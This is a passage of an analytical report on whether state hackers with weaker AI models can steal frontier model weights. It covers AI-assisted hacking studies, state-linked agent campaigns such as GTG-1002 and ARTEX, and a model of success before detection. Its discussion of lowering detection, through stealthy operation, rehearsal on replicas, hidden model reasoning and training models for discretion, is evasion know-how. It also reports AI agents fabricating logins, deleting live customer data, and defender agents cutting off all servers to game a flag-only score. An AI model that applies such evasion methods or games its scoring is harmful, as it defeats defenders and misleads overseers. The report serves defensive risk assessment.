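A smaller contest gives a direct but rough measure of human contribution. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied a 24-hour event at a university with 17 new challenges. They followed 41 of the human contestants, who could use an AI assistant, and separately ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges. Each agent used three Claude models in turn.

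The best agent solved 12 challenges without help, at a cost of just under $100, and would have come second overall. Its developers then let people watch the agent and intervene on the five challenges it had failed. Together they solved two more, enough for first place.

In one of those two, the agent had to analyse a program that opened a window, but the agent's environment had no screen. It spent its whole budget trying to get the program to run. A person told it to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and later suggested it look at more of the program, and the agent did the rest of the work.

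The product's own developers did this rerun, knowing which challenges the agent had failed. Tang and colleagues report no matching rerun without human help, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempt rather than the human help. Easy, medium and hard challenges were worth 300, 500 and 1,000 points, and the two extra solves added 800, so one was easy and the other medium. Even with people steering it, the agent failed one hard challenge and two medium ones.

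The same experiment also compared models. The best agent solved 12 challenges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ten with Claude Opus 4.1, which came out less than two months earlier. Human steering therefore added about as much as two months of model progress, although these numbers are very small. With Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, the agent solved only three challenges. Nothing in the contest suggests that a person could have added the nine needed to make up that difference.

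The contestants mostly added little to the AI's work. They had said they would work with it step by step, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. They rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the commands it suggested, and typically ran them and returned the output within 23 seconds. But the best players told the AI what they suspected and what they had observed, such as a deliberate delay in a server's reply.

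Players with more experience of AI succeeded in 62 per cent of their tasks, against 27 per cent for those with less. Tang and colleagues conclude that skill with AI can partly replace knowledge of security. But they measured AI experience by the number of security challenges each player had already solved with AI, so the gap probably reflects some security skill as well. Only three of the 41 players counted as experts in hacking contests.

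AISI similarly used models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. It got more conclusive results when people did more of the work, either by building a tailored test or by directing the model themselves. This is evidence that human effort helps on a real system, although AISI gives no figure for how much.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closest to testing whether people can make up for a weaker model. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or to Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight.

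The participants did not make up for the difference between the models, but a state might still do so by using more people. If the ratio carried over to hacking, 100 operators with the older model would do the work of about 55 with the newer one, and a government can afford the extra 45. The ratio would carry over badly if people using the weaker model stopped making progress before they reached the goal. The participants were making a program faster, not hacking. Every small improvement counts in that task, whereas an exploit that is nine-tenths finished may be worthless. METR also calls the study a pilot.

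No published hacking study appears to vary both a person's skill and the model's strength. The existing studies each cover part of the ground.

| Study | Skill of the people | Strength of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices and technical people | Not varied as a treatment; AI or no AI |
| Reverse-engineering experiment | Novices and experts | One assistant or none |
| NeuroGrid | Compared by rank, groups self-chosen | AI or no AI |
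| Tang and colleagues | One agent's developers, added afterwards | Three models, with no people |
| METR's pilot | Not varied | Two models, assigned at random |

The missing experiment would randomly assign professional hackers and less skilled people to use either a current closed model or an open-weight model several months behind it, and would also test both models alone. If the professionals narrowed the gap between the models on hard targets, that would directly support the claim that expertise can help make up for a weaker model. Intelligence services could already have run this experiment secretly.

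### The chess precedent

The argument that expert state hackers can make up for a weaker AI model has a parallel in chess. The computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants could use any mixture of people and computers. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, that teams of people and machines beat the strongest machines playing alone, and that the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

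But two American amateurs with three computers won, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Their skill was in deciding which positions the machines should examine more deeply and noticing when the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that a good process could matter more than the strength of the player or the power of the computer. If hacking resembles the chess of 2005, a state's best asset may be people who are very good at running agents, even if they aren't its best exploit writers.

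The advantage then faded over about a decade, with no clear end date. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, reported in Wired that human-computer teams won 53 games in a 2014 freestyle event, while computers playing alone won 42. By 2017, a program playing alone had reportedly won a later tournament by the same organisers, ahead of every human-assisted entry.

In chess, people used to supply long-term judgement to programs that were mainly good at calculation. Once the programs' judgement was also better than a grandmaster's, overruling them usually made the move worse. Near-perfect play also leaves few chances to win, and almost every game in top correspondence chess, where players may use computers, now ends in a draw.

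Human chess players thus stayed useful for well over a decade after a machine beat the best of them. This gives the claim some support, but expert hackers may not stay useful for as long. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task a model can finish doubles every few months, and chess programs improved far more slowly.

People also have an advantage in hacking that they lack in chess, where both players see the whole board. A state operator may know things about a target that no model has read, such as which contractor holds a password. That knowledge helps however strong the model is.

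### Rescuing, judging and choosing

An expert working with an agent has roughly three jobs: getting stalled runs moving again, deciding which results are real, and choosing what to attack. Stronger models are taking over some of these jobs faster than others.

Of the help that experts give AI agents, rescuing them from errors is becoming unnecessary fastest. Early in 2026, the International AI Safety Report described agents that still needed a person to recover from simple errors, according to TechInformed. By May, Mythos Preview had finished both of AISI's cyber ranges by itself. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that it completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before. OpenAI's research agents show the same trend.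 From March to October, their estimated rate of unaided success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent.

Weaker open-weight models still stall often, so a state's experts should be able to add most by getting them past those stalls. To estimate how much, suppose an attack has many steps and a run fails whenever the agent stalls. If the agent alone succeeds with probability P, and a person can fix a share r of its stalls, the chance of success becomes roughly P^(1−r). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, so its P is about 0.1, while one of the best closed models finished six in ten.

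| Share of stalls a person fixes | Weaker model (10% alone) | Stronger model (60% alone) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% |
| Half | 32% | 77% |
| Four in five | 63% | 90% |
| 19 in 20 | 89% | 97% |

The expert has to fix almost four in five of the weaker model's stalls before it does as well as the stronger model alone. The weaker model also stalls more than four times as often, about 2.2 times per run against 0.5, so it takes more of the expert's time. A laboratory with its own experts stays ahead whatever share of stalls is fixed, but its lead shrinks as that share rises. Both starting figures come from only ten runs, and the formula assumes that all stalls are equally fixable.

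That last assumption is the doubtful one. Almost any competent operator can put a run back on track, but if the next step needs an exploit that the model can't write, the operator has to write it herself, so her skill replaces the model's. Elite state teams have people who can write such exploits, which gives them an advantage over every group in the published studies. But these people are scarce, and they may take weeks over a step that a stronger model finishes in hours.

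Judging results is changing more slowly. Companies that tried Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring found the models worked best with experienced researchers who could check findings and tell exploitable flaws from noise, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw a false-positive rate of about 30 per cent, which fell as it taught the models about the systems they were searching. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, found Mythos Preview worse at confirming exploits than at reading source code.

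Most of these companies sell security expertise or products built on it, so they have an incentive to find that experts still matter. Part of Cisco's solution was to have the system make claims that software could check, and then check them. A stronger model can also prove more of its findings by building exploits, so expert checking helps a state team with a weaker model more than it helps a laboratory, but it takes up the experts' time.

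Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Axios that attackers will not need to learn how to direct these tools as defenders have, because they already know how attacks work. Researchers outside government are making similar progress with less capable models. Lawfare argues that open-weight models cannot yet run whole campaigns alone but already help expert users find flaws faster. Neither Klarich nor Lawfare supports the point with a measurement, but both agree with Schneier's view, in Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, that today's systems "all do better in the hands of skilled attackers".

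Choosing what to attack depends least on the model, because it relies so heavily on private knowledge and a government's priorities. Hacking contests give some idea of what is left for people when models handle the technical work. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) draws on a season of contests, the researchers' own play and three interviews. At one event, Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the other three, one involved about eight gigabytes of data, which was too much for the tools to take in; one was a video game on a physical console; and one required talking the organisers into something in person.

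Macaulay and colleagues also list new mathematics and some attacks that depend on precise timing as still needing people, but they expect the list to shrink as published solutions enter training data. Working at a console and talking to people should remain human tasks for longer. Many of the 38 ways RAND lists to steal model weights also depend on access to people or buildings, and state services have staff trained for that work.

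## What state-linked operations with AI have shown

The claim's third premise is that state services use their skilled people, money and custom software with AI. To support the whole claim, a real case would also have to show a team using a weaker model to break into a target that the model couldn't have breached alone, and no public case clearly shows this.

### GTG-1002

The best-documented operation is the September 2025 campaign in which a group that Anthropic believes is Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among its roughly 30 targets. As many as four break-ins succeeded, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*.

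The hackers built a framework that divided each intrusion into small tasks for several copies of Claude, tracked progress and started each new stage. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to attacking, when to use stolen logins to go further into a network, and what data to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, the model ran for one to four hours and the operator worked for two to ten minutes. At ten minutes per four-hour run, one person could supervise 24 runs at once.

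Those figures probably understate the human share. Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service, and it found signs that the group handed its access to other teams, whose work Anthropic couldn't measure. People also had to catch the model's mistakes, such as when it reported logins that did not work or presented public information as important discoveries.

Outsiders doubted the attribution to China more than the account of the hacking. When Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025), no independent agency had confirmed that China was responsible. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had identified the attacker and which organisations were involved. Anthropic said it relied on the hackers' digital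 infrastructure and other clues. The Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation".

Even if Anthropic's account is entirely accurate, the hackers used a frontier laboratory's own model, so they were not making up for a weaker one. The case does show a state-linked team combining human direction with a custom scaffold. The team's other software was mostly free security tools, and Anthropic saw little advanced exploit development.

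### The campaign against Taiwan

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported a four-day hacking campaign in early July against an unnamed government in the Asia-Pacific region. The Financial Times identified the victim as Taiwan. Dream reconstructed the attack from an online archive of 1,395 files, according to Tom's Hardware. Up to eight AI agents worked in parallel. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The hackers then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

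Dream did not attribute the attack to any group or country. It judged a connection to China highly probable because the operators' messages were in Simplified Chinese, but that does not show that a government ordered the attack. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said only that the attacks it detected in July came from overseas, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* (The Straits Times, 2026).

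The two accounts also differ on how much the agents did. Dream's researchers called the attack autonomous from end to end, while the ministry, apparently describing the same campaign, said the hackers combined manual work with AI agents. The ministry could examine the attacked systems and Dream had the attackers' files, so each may have seen part of the campaign the other missed.

Dream could not tell which model powered the agents, so the campaign is not evidence about whether hackers can make up for a weaker model. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) mentions eight open-source models, but eight agents can all run on one model. In the same article, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck says that every confirmed way into the systems relied on familiar weaknesses, such as passwords based on employee numbers.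 Almost any model could easily exploit such weaknesses.

### Vapor Panda and DeepSeek

The case closest to the claim came in October 2026 and involved ARTEX, an open-source scaffold that a Chinese engineer had published in July. ARTEX gives a model hacking tools, a planner and a shared record of discoveries, and it works with most companies' models. Its author withdrew it on 8 October because hackers were abusing it, but copies still circulate.

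In the 11 days from 17 October, a China-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used the AI hacking framework ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, American semiconductor and defence companies, and telecoms providers. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the group mainly used a DeepSeek model, plus a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. If the second model came from an American laboratory and did the hardest parts, the case would be much weaker evidence that state hackers can make up for a weaker model.

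Vapor Panda used expertise, compute and scaffolding. A human operator stepped in at decision points, and in one intrusion the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the price AISI gives for DeepSeek V4-Pro on its ranges, that many tokens would cost about $17, compared with almost $1,200 for Claude Opus. Using that many tokens in each of 200 intrusions would cost about $3,300 with V4-Pro, so this operation needed far less than a state's budget for compute.

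The operator also supplied login keys that a better model would not have had. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the mail server's user directory, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The directory contained login keys that had probably not changed since. Another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 email leak, helped the agent get from the mailboxes into the internal network. CrowdStrike did not name the victim, but Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* points out similarities with a breach of the Greek foreign ministry, which Greece's cybersecurity chief has blamed on a known Chinese group.

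It is unclear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations, or fewer than one in 20, but The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that it also said about 140 had been compromised, including cases in which it has only moderate confidence. GTG-1002's success rate of about one in eight falls between the rates implied by these two counts, so the cases don't show whether the group with the frontier model did better.

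The comparison would be difficult even with good figures, because the attacks were 13 months apart. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks, and Opus 4.5 came out about two months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002. So by late 2026 a Chinese team could have had an open-weight model that was better at these tasks than the closed model GTG-1002 used. A foreign ministry that still has its 2022 keys is no harder to attack than it was then, so the attackers' absolute ability matters more than their distance from the frontier. That distance matters against a target that improves its defences with each new model, as a frontier laboratory can.

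Researchers disagree about how skilled the operators were. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said Vapor Panda was sophisticated even before it used AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers, iTnews reports. Both could be right, since a capable group may give routine work to its junior staff. But if the hackers were unsophisticated, the campaign is weak evidence of what elite operators can add to a weaker model.

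### The same tools in other hands

An attacker who stole data from South Korean financial companies in the autumn also ran ARTEX on a DeepSeek model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably an individual after money. Vapor Panda differed in its choice of targets and in the stolen material it had saved for years.

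In a campaign against 460 targets, mostly in China and neighbouring countries, the attacker used DeepSeek, an open-weight model, as an autonomous agent to look for weak points, but the confirmed damage came from manual exploitation, according to Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker was probably one person, according to IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026). This fits the claim that skilled hackers can make up for a weaker model, but the attacker was apparently not a state operator.

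Other China-linked groups have adopted ARTEX. Microsoft found that a group it calls Storm-0940 went from choosing a target to gaining privileged cloud access in under three hours in several cases. The group tried to enter more than 2,250 environments belonging to customers of a ConnectWise backup service. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 environments the group had compromised.

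The most valuable reported targets are US government agencies. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* says the New York Times reported on 4 December that hackers tied to China were suspected of using ARTEX to breach several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. China denied it, and the extent of the breaches is unclear. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* adds that such tools flood targets with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws. If the report is right, even important targets can be easy to breach.

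The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reached a similar view after responding to many such incidents. In November it said that these frameworks let attackers work faster and against more targets, but do not change their techniques or the flaws they exploit, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Meyers said that hacking by hand took up to 40 commands an hour, and that with ARTEX the rate could exceed 1,500. That speed helps a team reach many more organisations, but it helps less against a single laboratory that has already fixed its known flaws.

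ARTEX can use Claude or GPT models, yet the FBI found that most attackers ran it on Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's small Flash models. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports the FBI's explanation that these models are cheap and capable enough and have few visible safeguards. So hackers who could have tried a stronger model often settled for a weaker one. This is fair evidence that the gap in model capability matters little against neglected systems, which the FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding. Attackers with harder targets might choose differently.

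Some state-linked hackers use stronger and weaker models together. Chinese hackers who attacked government systems in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan used Claude Code with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). Because they also used Claude, they had less of a gap in model quality to make up for.

### What AI companies and security researchers have seen

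Most recorded uses of AI by state hackers are more ordinary than these campaigns. In late 2025, government-backed groups used Google's Gemini to write code, gather information on targets and research publicly known flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (2026). By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use.

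That month Google also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google may have prevented this by finding it first (*Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*). This is the most relevant finding for a well-defended laboratory because it concerns a new flaw. But wide use soon exposes a zero-day, so a state team trying to steal one laboratory's weights would be more likely to save one for that target.

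Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The account holders all used an American company's service and were caught, so they may differ a good deal from a state's best operators.

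### The National Cyber Security Centre's forecasts

In 2024, Britain's NCSC forecast how much AI would help different attackers over the following two years. It judged that the most capable states were best placed to use AI, but expected some of the largest gains among the least skilled attackers, who were starting from a low base.

| Activity | Highly capable states | Less-skilled hackers and criminals |
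|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, social engineering and passwords | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift |

The forecast for movement through networks was too cautious. Within the two years it covered, GTG-1002 used Claude to test stolen logins across its victims' internal systems.

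In its latest formal assessment, a 2025 forecast to 2027, the NCSC thought it highly likely that the spread of AI hacking tools would let a wider range of state and non-state attackers break into systems. It also expected weak security to create more openings for capable state-linked groups and for criminals. The spread of ARTEX a year later fits that forecast well. Both assessments support the view that states use AI well, but neither estimates how much a state's expertise would make up for a weaker model, so they don't show that the model gap stops mattering.

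### The operations nobody finds

Investigators find careless or noisy operations most easily. Dream worked from files that had ended up online, and CrowdStrike found the South Korean attacker's notes and session histories in folders open to anyone. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) explains that agent frameworks are also noisy because they currently favour speed over stealth. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) reports that by early November researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and that the FBI thought the real number of installations was much higher. A top-tier state team should make fewer of these mistakes.

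The operations most relevant to the claim are especially hard to detect. The company that runs Claude or Gemini has a record of hackers' requests, but no outside company has one when hackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. A victim may then see only commands that a person or an ordinary script could also have sent. If the AI only helped to write the attack software, there may be even less evidence of its use. Bitdefender found that suspected Chinese hackers had used AI while developing malware against Central Asian governments, and Greig (2026) reports in *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware* that the operation had been running for nearly a year.

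If investigators find half of all noisy operations but only one in 50 careful ones, a public record of ten noisy cases and one careful one probably reflects about 20 noisy operations and 50 careful ones. These detection rates are hypothetical and the real ones are unknown, but many cases could be hidden. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed states were behind about 75 per cent of them. That is about 150 state-linked incidents, far more than the handful of detailed public accounts of state hackers using AI.

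However, the undetected operations may not support the claim. Some will have used no AI, since a team that can already break in with older methods has little reason to rely on an AI agent that makes up logins. The companies that publish these cases also mostly sell AI or protection against it, so they have a reason to emphasise AI's role. Public reports may therefore exaggerate how much AI matters in the attacks that investigators find, and omit the best teams.

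## Work done in private and work the defender can see

Whether investigators ever find an operation depends partly on where the hackers work. Hackers with a copy of the software a laboratory runs can search it for flaws in private, on their own machines, for months without the laboratory knowing. Trying to get into the laboratory's network, or to move around inside it, is exposed work, which leaves traces that a person or a program may notice. Extra computation helps far more with private work. The claim's fourth premise, that the attacker's gains survive a defender who is watching, therefore depends on how much of an operation is exposed.

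Wei and colleagues, who improved a hacking system with $36 of computing, divide targets in a similar way. They call an environment non-stateful if the attacker can reset it after a failure or practise on identical copies, as with a program on the attacker's own computer. A stateful environment keeps the effects of earlier actions, as with a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. In their analysis, an attacker can retry freely in a non-stateful environment but gets one attempt in a stateful one. Retries produced most of their system's improvement, so much of it would be lost against a stateful target.

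The two distinctions don't match exactly. A network can keep a full record of a failed attack that nobody reads, and the owner of a website that treats every visit as new may be watching closely. For a team trying to steal model weights, being noticed is the bigger danger, because a locked account closes one route while an investigation may close them all.

Teams can do some of the exposed work in private instead. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who studies a target, builds a copy that behaves like it and practises on the copy, although studying the target may attract attention. A model's reasoning between actions is also private, since the defender can see only the commands that follow. A team can therefore spend more tokens on planning each move without raising an alarm.

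### The chance of success before detection

Suppose each exposed attempt has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability p. The defender catches it, and ends the campaign, with probability d. Otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again. Let S be the chance that the attacker succeeds before the defender catches on. If nothing happens on the first attempt, the attacker is back at the start with the same chance S, so

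S = p + (1 − p − d)S

which simplifies to

S = p / (p + d)

The values below are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones for a laboratory.

| Attacker | p | d | Success before detection | Average attempts before the campaign ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, quiet operation | 2% | 1% | 67% | 33 |
| Weaker model, noisy operation | 2% | 10% | 17% | 8 |
| Stronger model, noisy operation | 5% | 10% | 33% | 7 |

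S is the chance of success for an attacker who never gives up, so the formula doesn't include the number of attempts. In the quiet case, ten attempts give a 17.5 per cent chance of success and 100 give 63.5 per cent, but the chance never exceeds 67 per cent however many attempts the attacker makes. In private work d is zero, so S is 100 per cent for any p above zero. There the weaker model needs 149 attempts for a 95 per cent chance and the stronger one needs 59, and a government can easily pay for the difference. In the noisy case, no budget can raise the weaker model's chance from 17 per cent to the stronger model's 33 per cent.

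Success in exposed work depends on the ratio of p to d, so an operator can make up for a lower p by lowering d. If a patient operator cut the weaker model's d from 10 to 4 per cent, it would match the stronger model's 33 per cent chance of success. Cutting d to 1 per cent would make it twice as likely to succeed as the stronger model. Lowering d may be the most valuable thing an elite team adds to a weaker model, and a team with years to work has time to do it.

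Separate campaigns raise the total chance of success because each one starts with an unsuspecting defender. Three independent campaigns with a 17 per cent chance each give a 42 per cent chance of at least one success, which is better than one campaign with the stronger model. A leading state that can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year could run three such campaigns. But a laboratory that catches one campaign will probably fix whatever the hackers used. If each failure halves the next campaign's chance, even an endless series has only about a 31 per cent chance of succeeding. A state can avoid some of this by changing targets. If it would accept any of five laboratories' weights, it has a 60 per cent chance of at least one success at 17 per cent each, provided that the laboratories don't warn each other.

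This need to succeed against one target, or a few, separates weight theft from most crime. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents don't have to be expert hackers to be effective, because an attacker can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost. The attacker they assume is a criminal without state capabilities who wants the most profit from many victims. With a 17 per cent chance of success against each target, that criminal would break into about 170 of 1,000 companies and could ignore the failures. A state team that fails at the one laboratory it cares about can't make up for it by succeeding elsewhere.

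The stronger model's advantage also grows with the number of exposed stages. If the route to the weights has three exposed stages, each with the odds in the table, the noisy weaker model gets through all three about 0.5 per cent of the time. The stronger model succeeds about 3.7 per cent of the time, or eight times as often, and the quiet operation 30 per cent.

### Trials with a defender present

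Most tests of hacking models provide no evidence about d because nobody defends the target. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two ranges and finds that performance rose with inference compute without levelling off. Neither those ranges nor Zero Energy had an active defender, so using extra tokens carried no risk.

Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes AI security agents, has run several trials with both attackers and defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches on a Hack The Box platform. In each match, two teams of agents received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so neither side had a better model.

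| Result, out of 46 teams | Share |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Fixed at least one flaw in their own | 54.3% |
| Fixed a flaw and kept the service fully running | 23.9% |
| Also kept the opponent out | 15.2% |

The defenders look better than the attackers, but the difference is no longer statistically significant once the defenders also have to keep the service running. A later paper from the company, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues' *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), cites this as refuting the idea that AI favours attackers, which goes too far. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the break-in rate and the 23.9 per cent figure runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The matches also don't measure d, because "detection" in them means finding a flaw in one's own machine, whether or not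 an intruder is present. An attacker has no time to be patient in 15 minutes, or in the 20-minute matches between models in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025).

The same later paper reports that agents did better with software that maps the possible routes of attack and calculates each side's best moves, beating unguided agents two to one in matches of this kind. A good scaffold therefore seems to help in a contest as well as on an undefended range, but both sides can use one.

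*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports longer trials with intruders and defenders on the same network. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked four simulated networks, first undefended and then protected by AI agents running on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model of the company's own. On the networks of six and 30 machines, the attacker had 60 minutes to collect hidden strings, or flags. The results below for those two networks come from the set-ups in which the defenders covered every machine. On the other two networks, which were more complex, the defenders had a 30-minute head start, full documentation and administrators' passwords.

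| Network | Undefended | Opus 4.6 defending | Smaller model defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Company, about 20 machines | 11 machines taken in 4 h 11 min | 6 taken in 12 h 9 min | 11 taken in 4 h 45 min |
| Two organisations, about 15 machines | 16 taken in about 48 h | 0 in 6 h 53 min | 0 in 4 h 39 min |

On the first two networks the defence was perfect with either model, and on the one with 30 machines it cost as little as $1.31. But on that network the agents got this result by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which didn't lower their score because only captured flags counted. A laboratory can't cut off the servers that its researchers use. In the 15-minute matches, the requirement to keep services running more than halved the defenders' success rate. When a single agent defended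 only one machine on the 30-machine network, the attacker went round it and still took 18 to 21 flags.

On the company network, the Opus defenders slowed the attacker but did not stop it. They changed the passwords but left the default logins on their monitoring software, whose records contained the new passwords. The attacker found the new passwords and took control of the domain, the system that manages every account on the network. It needed three times as long as it had without a defender, and took over about half as many machines.

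The comparison for the two organisations overstates the defence's advantage. The undefended attacker took 16 machines in about 48 hours over five sessions. The defended attacker took none, but the researchers ended those runs after less than seven hours, when it had stopped making progress. In an undefended session of a little over four hours, the attacker took three machines, so measured against that session the defence's advantage was three machines rather than 16. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran each defended case on the two more complex networks only once, so chance could explain much of the variation.

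### How much noise AI agents make

In these trials, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instructed the AI attackers to work quietly, but the attackers scanned the networks and guessed passwords so heavily that the monitoring software logged thousands of alerts. The researchers concluded that their trials probably overestimate how well AI defenders detect intruders. For a state team, telling a model to be discreet isn't enough, and a skilled operator can help it avoid detection.

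Better models haven't yet removed that need. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) has 14 tasks based on mistakes that AI agents made in real security tests, such as deleting a customer's live data to prove they had access. Each task can be solved discreetly or recklessly. Eight models attempted each task five times, including the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and the closed models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No model solved the task discreetly in more than 54 per cent of its runs.

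That figure can't stand in for d. Three AI models judged whether each run was discreet, with no real monitoring software, and the prompts didn't ask for stealth. A careful team would ask for stealth and train its model for it. Dawson and Wood suggest that models lack this discipline because their training rewards finishing the task and ignores the traces left behind, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a government with records of its own quiet operations could use them to train a model to be discreet.

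AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search by AI models for weaknesses in a copy of the cloud platform that AISI's researchers use. The copy had the same defences and alarms as the original but no real users or data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't see. One of them found a five-step way to do this, using less than £150 of tokens.

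One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials. So d was apparently zero for one product and well above zero for another, on the same network and with the same attacker. A team that uses compute to make up for a weak model also makes repeated attempts, and these may raise d without raising S.

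Weaker models tend to need more actions for the same result. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, the small DeepSeek model took 145 actions per challenge and GPT-5.5 took 21. If every action had a one in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm, the defender would notice the DeepSeek model on 13.5 per cent of challenges and GPT-5.5 on 2.1 per cent. On a monitored network, using a weaker model would then affect both halves of the ratio, lowering p and raising d.

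A patient operator can take fewer actions by choosing each one carefully, but this gives up much of what makes AI agents useful, because someone who reviews every command can't run thousands of them an hour. The closer a team gets to the quiet case in the table, the more its success depends on the operator's skill and the less on how many tokens it uses.

None of these studies gives a value for d against professional defenders. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), which examines AI agents as a cheap way to simulate attacks, leaves measuring d to future research but notes that the agents' traces correspond to events that standard monitoring tools already look for.

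### Late responses and unequal attempts

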